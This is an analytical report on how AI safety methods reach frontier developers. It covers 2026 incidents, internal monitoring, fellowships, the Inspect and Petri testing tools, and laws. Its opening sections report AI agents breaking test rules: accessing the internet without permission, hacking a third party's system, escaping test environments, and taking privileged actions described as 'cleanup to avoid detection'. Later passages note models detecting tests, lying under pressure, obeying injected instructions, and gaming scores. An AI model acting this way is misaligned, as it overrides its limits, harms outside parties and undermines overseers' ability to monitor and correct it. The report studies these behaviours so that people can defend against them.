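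OpenAI missed other opportunities. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw agents break the rules by accessing the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and began repairs. Hacking tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered. More monitoring would probably have helped, but OpenAI also needed clearer rules about who must be told about such behaviour and when to stop a test.

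Better-designed tests might have removed much of the motive. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's system. A working abort command would not have restricted the model's hacking ability.

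### Chan's criticism and the companies' changes

At a briefing on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, criticised AI companies' internal use of models before outsiders see them. "Internal safeguards have not been deployed," he said, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Chan thought that running models with hacking safeguards off and doing too little red-teaming might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not name one. He also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release do not represent how those companies use the model.

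The companies' own statements support his first criticism in the case of hacking tests, but it would be too broad as a description of all internal use. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents, and Anthropic used sandboxes or auto mode for its most autonomous ones.

Good evidence supports his second criticism. If a model's behaviour can differ a hundredfold depending on its instructions and software, testing the finished product reveals little about the risk of running the same model in research. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

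Both companies had announced changes by the end of August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also restricted internet access and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It had not yet reached its goal of monitoring every use of a model with tools, and it was still developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

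Anthropic introduced a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company added a similar classifier to higher-risk training and extended its transcript monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor each run as it happens. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). In the earlier incidents, such a claim had been false. Isolation cannot be the only protection, because some tests need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the tests where the model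 took unauthorised actions.

These announcements are good evidence that both companies have begun using more safeguards internally, but not that the safeguards work well. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino. That could mean the new protections failed to contain an agent, better monitoring caught one sooner, or both.

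The companies' incentives partly explain why these changes came so late, because safeguards on internal work mainly slow researchers down. OpenAI acknowledged that it adopted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity".

But Anthropic had already diverted substantial resources to internal security before the incidents. In April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It still overlooked its hacking tests. Anthropic later wrote that an exercise containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk, and that it needed to change how it assesses such threats.

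## Hiring and the need for someone inside the company

Outside researchers lack the access needed to connect a safeguard to a developer's systems. They can publish a method and release its code, but they cannot run it on an unreleased model, rewrite it for the company's private software, or find out which team would have to operate it. They also cannot argue for it when that team divides up its computing power and staff time. An employee can do all of this, so having a supporter inside the company may matter as much to a method's adoption as how good the method is.

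### The work between a paper and a product

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, explained the obstacle to Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025. Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and working in many languages. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly make something else worse, so Google can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah said his team usually knows what it should do and struggles more with implementing it, so it needed more people who were happy to build the obvious thing, and more software engineering relative to machine learning research.

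He added that filters outside the model are easier to change because they leave the weights alone. Activation probes share this advantage, which may have helped Google adopt them. Even so, adopting them took a lot of work by people who did not write the paper. Kramár and six coauthors thank 15 people by name from Gemini Introspection, a separate group at Google that worked on adding probes to the production versions of Gemini. Other colleagues supplied test data, engineering tools and a version of Gemini trained only to be helpful. The harmless examples included real user traffic, with personal information removed, that no outsider could have collected.

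An outsider could have designed the probe, however, and outsiders partly did. For example, the team's selected design uses window averaging, an idea McKenzie and colleagues had published in 2025. McKenzie is neither an author of the Gemini paper nor thanked in it. The idea apparently reached Google without McKenzie changing jobs, but at least 22 Google employees worked on the research or on putting probes into the product.

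### Methods that arrived with people

Fellowships are a common way for outside researchers to join a developer. MATS, one of the largest, pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. In its summer 2023 cohort, Nina Panickssery worked under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which describes a method for steering a model with directions derived from contrasting prompts. According to MATS, Panickssery later joined Anthropic as a research scientist. In September 2025, Anthropic used similar steering to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5.

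Panickssery moved to Anthropic before the technique was used in the audit, but there is no good evidence that the move caused its use. MATS's account does not connect Panickssery with the audit, and Hubinger already worked at Anthropic and knew the method. The technique is also simple enough for an interpretability team to learn from the paper.

The link is stronger for a method that Anthropic's own staff helped to develop. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Researchers run the model they want to study, record its activations, and insert them into a second prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word?" At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation h becomes

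h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the recorded activation and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ is (3, 9). The scaling gives every recorded activation the same influence, whichever layer it came from.

In one test, models gave hints about a secret word they had been trained never to state. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 hours on one chip. Outsiders could do that, but they had no access to Claude's activations. Seven of the paper's 11 authors worked at MATS, universities or the nonprofit Truthful AI. The other four worked at Anthropic, whose staff ran the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5.

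Anthropic soon used a related tool. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* (2026) notes that the system card for Claude Mythos describes "activation verbalizers" that built on Activation Oracles, released only months earlier. In one episode, after the model had gained privileges it was not supposed to have, the tool described the model's activations as "cleanup to avoid detection", although the model's written reasoning did not mention this. Such descriptions can be wrong, but they gave the auditors something to investigate.

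Collaboration with insiders very probably explains much of the speed. Four Anthropic employees had helped write this paper, so the company did not have to discover it. Two of them, Kit Fraser-Taliente and Subhash Kantamneni, were later the first two names on Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders, which the company used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. The post encourages outside researchers by suggesting that a good technique could reach the most advanced models within weeks, which is too optimistic as a general lesson.

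In another case, Anthropic reports that a member of its fellowship programme developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. It calls this work a key component of the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4. The claim appears in an advertisement for the programme, so Anthropic had a reason to overstate the fellow's contribution. But Anthropic explicitly says it used the work, and the fellow was working with the company before it adopted the method.

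In all three cases, someone at Anthropic took part before the work was finished. Hiring or collaboration may therefore matter more for choosing a problem the company already wants to solve than for delivering a completed method. These cases cannot show how often this route works, because outsiders are unlikely to hear about it when a researcher joins a company that never uses their method.

### Where fellows go

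MATS announced in 2026 that it had trained more than 500 researchers. Of those who graduated before 2025, 80% worked directly in AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. These figures do not show how many work for frontier developers or whether any developer uses their research.

MATS tried to answer the first question by analysing an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, but the figures are not reliable. Of 18 respondents from one recent cohort, 94% reportedly worked at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier developers. Both figures can be true only if nearly all the respondents were counted in both categories. The survey's 123 respondents chose to take part, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to do so.

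When the same survey asked alumni how the programme had helped them, the most common answer was increased skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference together received 75, so for many fellows the programme was partly a way to become known to employers.

Anthropic's programme leads to one developer much more directly. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety, and over 40% received an offer, according to an Anthropic job advertisement. Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's researchers propose, so the company is more likely to want the results. The programme's successes are therefore weak evidence about the prospects of an idea that nobody at a developer asked for.

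### Whether developers ignore outside research

Some outside researchers believe that developers build their own methods and largely ignore published ones. They think no company searches the literature for the best way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, for example, because its staff will invent a technique and use that. Others reply that company leaders worry enough about their own technology to adopt a method that clearly works, if someone explains it to the right people.

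Shah's account falls between these positions. He believes companies do care about safety, but he recommends that outsiders think of them as apathetic because everyone is busy and each change takes so long. An outsider should therefore explain exactly what the company needs to do and why the change will not damage anything else.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he first advised researchers to ask someone at the company whether a project would be useful before spending much time on it, which he said surprisingly few do. He also advised them to check that the company cares about the problem. A year or two earlier, many researchers had published jailbreaks as proof that developers could not align their models. Google DeepMind did not think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious danger, and had not tried to stop jailbreaks. It wanted the research once the models improved.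 Finally, he said that a company is more likely to use a solution, an evaluation or a metric than a study that only improves understanding.

This advice is practical, but it cannot work for everyone. Shah already receives too many emails to answer most of them properly, and he said such requests had begun to feel like a burden. Researchers who know someone on his team have an advantage, whatever the quality of their work.

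The outside work Shah found most useful came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, or ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Redwood distinguishes between trusted models, which are too weak to be dangerous, and untrusted ones, which are more capable and need monitoring. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's framework changed how Shah thought about evaluating the monitoring. He expected arguments of this kind to become the company's main case that Gemini is safe to use internally. Redwood influenced the company's plans from outside, though that falls short of adoption.

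Shah's evidence has limits. He runs a safety team that was hiring, and he called such teams probably the biggest technical force for making AI systems safe. Someone in his position would naturally notice the importance of insiders, but he also has direct experience of why good ideas stall, which most outside critics lack.

### A few insiders with little budget

Having someone inside does not help much if they have no influence. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical company in a hurry, where only ten employees take seriously the risk that AI systems will pursue their own goals against human wishes. Its leaders talk about AI risk but do not care much about this one. The ten are free to build things, as in many startups, but they have little influence. They succeed only as long as letting them continue is easier for the company than firing them.

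Shlegeris, who works at Redwood, concludes that a ten-person safety team inside an AI company must choose measures that use few resources and don't make other people's work harder, or colleagues will remove those measures. The team could still use complicated methods if it handled all the complexity itself. He sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's computing power, and suggests that outsiders do research now that such a team could use later.

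In the comments, Shah objected that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work, since even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. He thought monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact was probably an exception, particularly if the same analysis gave the company something else it wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded similar monitoring after the break-ins of 2026.

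Commenters also thought 3% of the computing power was too generous an estimate. Ten people would be 1% of the staff at a company with 1,000 researchers, and Shah guessed that they would get about 0.3% of the computing power because the company would value their work less. At a company with 100,000 chips, that is 300 chips instead of 3,000. He thought they could still do useful work with the smaller share, and the training time for the Activation Oracles supports this view. If 300 chips could divide the work perfectly, they would train the 70-billion-parameter version in 18 minutes. Computing power is therefore probably a smaller problem for such a team than getting colleagues to cooperate.

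Shlegeris still thinks that ten people are much better than none. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes roughly the present situation in similar terms, but concludes that outsiders will have to enforce even basic good practice because companies do not adopt it under competitive pressure. The two views are compatible, since a company that must comply with a rule also needs employees who know how to do so.

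### Whether safety researchers should join a developer

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Only Anthropic decides what goes into that document, though outsiders can criticise it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that the job might be the best way for him to help, and that he would learn how his abstract ideas about alignment work in practice.

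One objection to the task itself is that a better constitution does little good if the main danger is a model that disobeys it. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but replies that obedient models can also cause catastrophes, and that many cases fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience.

Another objection is that Anthropic may do more harm than good by intensifying the race to build powerful AI. Carlsmith thinks the company is probably beneficial overall, because it can set good industry norms and share evidence of danger, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks someone can do good inside a harmful organisation. Still, he puts the chance that powerful AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and writes that a wiser world would not currently allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence.

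Some readers found this a better argument for staying away. One commenter wrote that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working against the company, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss and support efforts to restrain AI development, but he argues that people also need to use any pause to learn how to make AI safe, and that insiders can promote restraint too, for example by sharing evidence of danger. That is a reasonable defence of having some safety researchers inside companies, but it does not settle how many there should be.

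The main drawback is that a researcher who joins a developer is no longer an independent critic of it. Carlsmith negotiated unusually clear terms. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write about anything else if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He acknowledges that social pressure and lack of time could still limit what he says. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since abandoned. The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 gave employees elsewhere another reason for caution.

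Money can influence people who believe they are independent. In a discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, someone who argues inside Anthropic for commercially costly measures said they had never noticed their financial interest having an effect. Another participant replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the first agreed that this was a risk. Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic.

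Fellowships can produce outside critics as well as take them away, because some alumni start independent organisations. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI's models, among the companies that MATS alumni co-founded. Other alumni leave safety work altogether. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found three early alumni who were working or interning on AI capabilities in 2024.

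Hiring also concentrates expertise. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the field's safety researchers, and his only real answer is that he is well suited to the job. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave companies that have very few safety staff, but he makes an exception for Anthropic because so many people there would try to introduce reasonable safeguards that one more adds much less. By this reasoning, a programme that sends over a third of its fellows to Anthropic is placing them where they are least needed to implement safeguards.

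Other developers benefit only if the methods also leave the company, and some safety research is never published. Even a published method may depend on private code and on colleagues who know how to run it. Shlegeris suggests that if an irresponsible company takes the lead, its more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize research the leader could adopt over making their own products safer. Karvonen and colleagues made their Activation Oracles easier to adopt by releasing the code and trained models, which any developer can try without hiring the people who made them.

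## Open tools and shared tests as a route into practice

Released code can partly replace a supporter inside the company. It helps most with tests, because every team that tests AI models needs much the same software to connect the test to each model, sandbox agents, run the test and record the results. According to the UK AI Security Institute, when each team builds this software in its own way, test designers lose time to setup, and other people struggle to reuse their tests or reproduce their results.

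With a common format, teams can share most of the work of connecting tests to models. Linking 200 tests separately to six companies' models would take 1,200 connections. If all the tests use the same format, six connections are enough, one for each company.

### Inspect, a common format for tests

The institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with prompts in one column and correct answers, or guidance for grading, in another. The solver determines how the model works on each prompt. The simplest solver sends the prompt and collects the response, while others make the model criticise its own answer or run it as an agent with tools. The scorer grades the final output, either by comparing text or by having another model judge it.

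The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* gives an example adapted from a psychological test of whether someone can follow what other people believe. In one prompt, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to predict where she will look for it. The dataset gives "pantry" as the answer. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and has the model criticise it. The scorer is a second model, because the answer may be a whole sentence. A researcher with access to another company's model can run the same test on it by changing the model name in the command.

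The results are comparable only if the solver also stays the same. A model that can revise its answers may score higher than one that answers once, even on identical questions.

Switching to a shared tool has drawbacks too. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the evaluator replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo expected that moving its existing tests might take weeks and introduce bugs, and that it would have less control over the design. But converting tests for partners who used other software had been painful, and Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that it would have needed months to build itself. Apollo also valued the support from Inspect's developers, who often answered complex questions within hours and whom it trusted to maintain the software for at least a few years. A researcher who publishes code with a paper and then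 starts another project cannot offer that support.

Other evaluators also rely on Inspect. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, a METR employee calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. More than 240 people have contributed to the software, and a companion library offers over 200 ready-made tests. When the UK AI Security Institute introduced it, the library included most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report.

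There is less evidence of use by the developers themselves. The clearest statement is in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), where xAI (also called SpaceXAI) says it used Inspect to run CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and that Grok 4 solved 43% of them without hints. This supports the grade "used once for a release". In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that companies around the world use its tools, but did not name any. Anthropic probably uses Inspect indirectly, because the public version of its auditing tool, Petri, now runs on Inspect.

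### How Petri audits a model

Inspect's simplest tests use fixed questions, but some misbehaviour appears only in a long conversation or when an agent has real power. Researchers used to build each of these situations by hand, including the fictional company, its emails and the agent's tools. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has AI models do most of this work.

An audit uses three models: an auditor that runs the test, a target that is tested, and a judge that grades the transcript. A researcher gives the auditor a seed, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. The auditor then invents a user, writes the target's instructions and sends the first message. If the target uses a tool, such as an email account, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor chooses each new message based on the target's last response. If the target refuses, the auditor can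 return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

By default, a conversation lasts up to 30 turns. The judge then scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including sycophancy and awareness of being tested, and cites the messages that justify each score. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full audit with more than 170 seeds typically takes a few hours.

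Researchers can also change one detail of a seed at a time to find out what causes a behaviour. Anthropic gave models routine office tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Whether a model tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders depended heavily on how much freedom its instructions gave it and whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were partly following a familiar storyline rather than weighing the harm.

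A company has a conflict of interest when it grades its own model against its competitors' models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore used two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both auditors tested each target model on 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts per target, and every judge scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other organisations will regard the results as neutral.

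The scores are useful for comparing models but do not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. For example, if only 20 of the 181 seeds gave a model a chance to deceive someone, a model that deceived at every opportunity would average 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models can also detect that Petri is testing them. In the 2026 version, a classifier checks the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem unrealistic to be rewritten. Together with more realistic seeds, this lowered the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47%. However, the researchers had made the temptations subtler and some models missed them, so a lower score for misbehaviour can mean that the model failed to detect the opportunity.

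Anthropic also gave Petri's auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. A judge comparing transcripts of possible reward hacking then mistook Petri's transcript for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. An add-on called Dish goes further by running the model being tested inside the software that surrounds it in the actual product.

Anthropic, which built Petri, has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Petri's grade there is "standing use everywhere". Outside Anthropic, researchers in the MATS fellowship were among the first users, and the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Chen and colleagues used it to study automated alignment researchers. In an exercise with OpenAI, Anthropic adapted its auditing agents to compare the two companies' models, but this does not show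 that OpenAI uses Petri.

xAI is again the best example of a company using a rival's open tool. For the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it audited its model with an internal tool built from Petri 2.0. It wrote its own scenarios and worked on making them more realistic. With only the published paper, xAI would first have had to build the auditor, the simulated tools and the judge.

### What test designers know about their users

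Many people who publish safety tests do not know whether any developer uses them. *Between Rigor and Reality* is based on interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia, between November 2025 and January 2026. Their work covered mental health, bias, toxicity and related subjects. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether model developers had adopted it. Even participants who had tried their benchmarks with clients lacked feedback on wider use.

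Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He expected published questions to end up in models' training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had intended to, but lost the incentive because he did not know whether anyone was using it. Another would have needed new data that were hard to get.

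The industry participants relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback for their own safety decisions, because they could keep adapting these to the product. They did not use published benchmarks for those decisions. System cards do include many published benchmarks, but a company can use one set of tests for public comparison and another for internal decisions.

With only five participants, the study is too small to show how common any of this is. The researchers found them mainly through their own contacts and social media, and it is unclear whether any worked for a frontier developer. Still, the results point to a problem that Inspect cannot solve. Its maintainers can keep an old test running on new models, but someone else has to replace questions the models have already seen. Petri is less vulnerable because its auditor writes a new conversation each time, although the seeds are public.

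### Toolkits in the wider industry

There is much more research on tools for responsible AI, a broader field that covers safety, fairness, transparency and privacy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Before 2022, few of these people knew about the free toolkits for checking whether a model treats groups fairly, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Studies since 2023 have found people using the toolkits in their daily work and adapting them to their products. They valued not having to build everything from scratch.

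The review does not measure how fast use grew, because the earlier and later studies interviewed different people. Most studies relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which developed one of the toolkits, but they also report the obstacles at length.

More than 120 of the studies found that people lacked the necessary knowledge. In a 2023 study led by Balayn, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A toolkit can make this mistake easier, since someone programming each measure would at least have to learn its definition.

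More than 120 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff and time, and startups struggled most. Free software saves teams some time, but managers can still refuse to postpone a launch.

Over 100 studies found that the available guidelines and tools were too general. Fairness toolkits mostly check a finished model's predictions and offer little help with choosing or labelling data. They also need adapting to each industry, since hospitals and banks face different rules and risks. Deng and colleagues favour designing tools with the people who will use them, but only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a new tool or process for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

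Frontier developers have more money and expertise than most of the companies in these studies, so lack of knowledge is probably a smaller obstacle for them. Low priority and poor fit seem more relevant. xAI's adaptation of Petri suggests that developers can fix poor fit themselves if the code is open and they want the result.

### Why tests spread more easily than training methods

In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports results from a dozen tests developed elsewhere, in addition to its audit with the tool built from Petri. It also mentions two training methods published by OpenAI. It says its refusal training is "similar in spirit" to the first, deliberative alignment, and that in some subjects it uses techniques similar to the second, which trains models to give safe answers instead of refusing outright. xAI could run most of the tests much as their designers published them, but it apparently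 built its own versions of the training methods.

Developers can adopt a test more easily than a training method, partly because a test leaves the model unchanged. If the test proves useless, the company has lost some computing and staff time. A training method, however, can make the model worse at something else, the problem Rohin Shah described at Google.

Outsiders can also run many tests without the developer's help. Anthropic tested 14 models from several developers in its first Petri study, using only the access any customer has. It would have needed the models' weights, and probably much of their training software, to try a new training method on them. A test designer can therefore show a developer results for its own model, while someone who invents a training method usually has to rely on results from a smaller model.

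Tests also produce figures that a company can publish, which training methods rarely do. Customers and officials can use results from well-known tests in a system card to compare the model with others, and a good score is useful publicity.

However, some of the difference may only reflect what developers disclose. They name their tests in system cards but describe their training vaguely, so outsiders are more likely to notice when a company adopts a test than when it adopts a training method. Learning from human feedback also shows that a training method can spread widely if it makes the product much better.

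A test can also change training once developers use its score as a target, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with an early Claude model.

### Results that nobody has to act on

A company can run a test, publish a bad result and release the model anyway. One participant in *Between Rigor and Reality* said that a safety benchmark score has no clear consequences, except that a company can use a good one to call its product safe.

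The table compares two of xAI's models on tests that appear in its published cards. Lower figures are better.

| Behaviour | Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure | MASK | 43% | 27% |
| Carrying out harmful tasks as an agent | AgentHarm | 14% | 30% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | AgentDojo | 2% | 33% |
| Helping with misuse in chat | Audit with Petri-based tool | 19% | 14% |
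| Helping with misuse when the system prompt encourages it | Audit with Petri-based tool | 16% | 32% |

xAI was already selling Grok 4 when it reported the 43% rate of lying, and considered the model low-risk overall. Grok 4.20 lied less, but did worse on three of the other four measures. The AgentHarm and AgentDojo results may not be fully comparable, because xAI had given Grok 4 protective instructions and it is unclear whether Grok 4.20 had them too. The last row comes from a single audit, and there xAI acknowledged the increase and attributed it to the model's greater obedience to system prompts. It released Grok 4.20 and judged that, with its safeguards, the model was not significantly riskier than earlier ones.

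That judgement may have been reasonable, since a company has to weigh many results and some improved. But xAI did not say what result would have stopped the release. Even a legal duty to test would not settle that question unless it also specified what a company must do after a bad result.

A company that uses a test voluntarily can stop reporting it. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published four months after the Grok 4.20 card, includes sections on lying and sycophancy but none on an automated alignment audit. xAI may have run one without giving it its own section, but the public evidence supports only a grade of "used once for a release" for Petri at xAI.

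## Laws, codes and company commitments

Governments have begun to make some safety practices compulsory. A rule can require a specific method, such as testing by outside experts. It can require a result, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and leave the method to the company. Or it can require disclosure, so that outsiders can criticise what the company does. Only a rule about methods leads directly to their adoption. A rule about results can do so indirectly if the company needs better methods to comply, and a disclosure rule can if the company fears embarrassment.

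### What the laws and the European code require

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires them to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to assess and reduce the risks. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The office can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says that refusing an information request is enough for a fine.

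A code of practice explains the duties in more detail. Developers can follow it or show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art". They can use a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out large-scale risk.

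This wording ties the duty to progress in research. If researchers publish a clearly better test, a developer that keeps using the old one may no longer comply. However, the developer and the AI Office can disagree about which methods are state of the art.

The code is more specific about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or further training. Elicitation can change a result greatly. For example, if a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of single attempts, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

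Developers do not always use even well-known elicitation methods. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, published in the log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models, but a rule about elicitation still addresses a real gap between research and practice.

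The code also requires independent outside evaluators. They should have access to a model's activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one, or if reasonable efforts to find them fail.

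American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

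| Instrument | In force | Duty closest to adopting research | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluate models with state-of-the-art tools and reduce large-scale risks | Result, with a general requirement about methods |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Use state-of-the-art elicitation and outside evaluators | Method |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Disclosure, plus keeping one's own promises |
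| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure, plus a required form of checking |

None of these laws, codes or commitments requires a named technical safeguard, such as an activation probe. The AI Act comes closest, with a separate rule that has required companies since August 2026 to use labels or digital watermarks to show when AI generated an image or when a user is talking to a chatbot (Fortune, 2026).

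The EU's fines can be much larger than those in California or New York. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales, which is $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of that company's sales.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

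California law holds companies to their own safety frameworks, so it can only be as strict as the promises in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk management organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. They based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored a firm promise higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

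Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scores 75% on audits and 10% on risk thresholds, and another scores the reverse, both average 42.5%, but their peer ceiling is 75%. For all 12 companies, the peer ceiling was 54%.

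| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The median company could therefore triple its score by making promises that at least one competitor already makes. The gap is largest in governance, where seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audits. Risk analysis seems to have a different problem, because even the best scores are low and no company has a good approach for others to copy. Similarly, most frameworks offer little against loss of control except plans for further research.

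The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI promised to share test results but initially released Grok 4 without a model card. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although two broader assessments of safety practice put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

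A law that enforces these promises can encourage companies to make vaguer ones, since a company can hardly violate a statement that it "may consider" a safeguard. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. Companies have also weakened their frameworks without legal pressure. xAI's draft set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in hacking tests, but the final version left them out. The EU code limits this problem by requiring companies to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

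### Whether rules have changed what developers do

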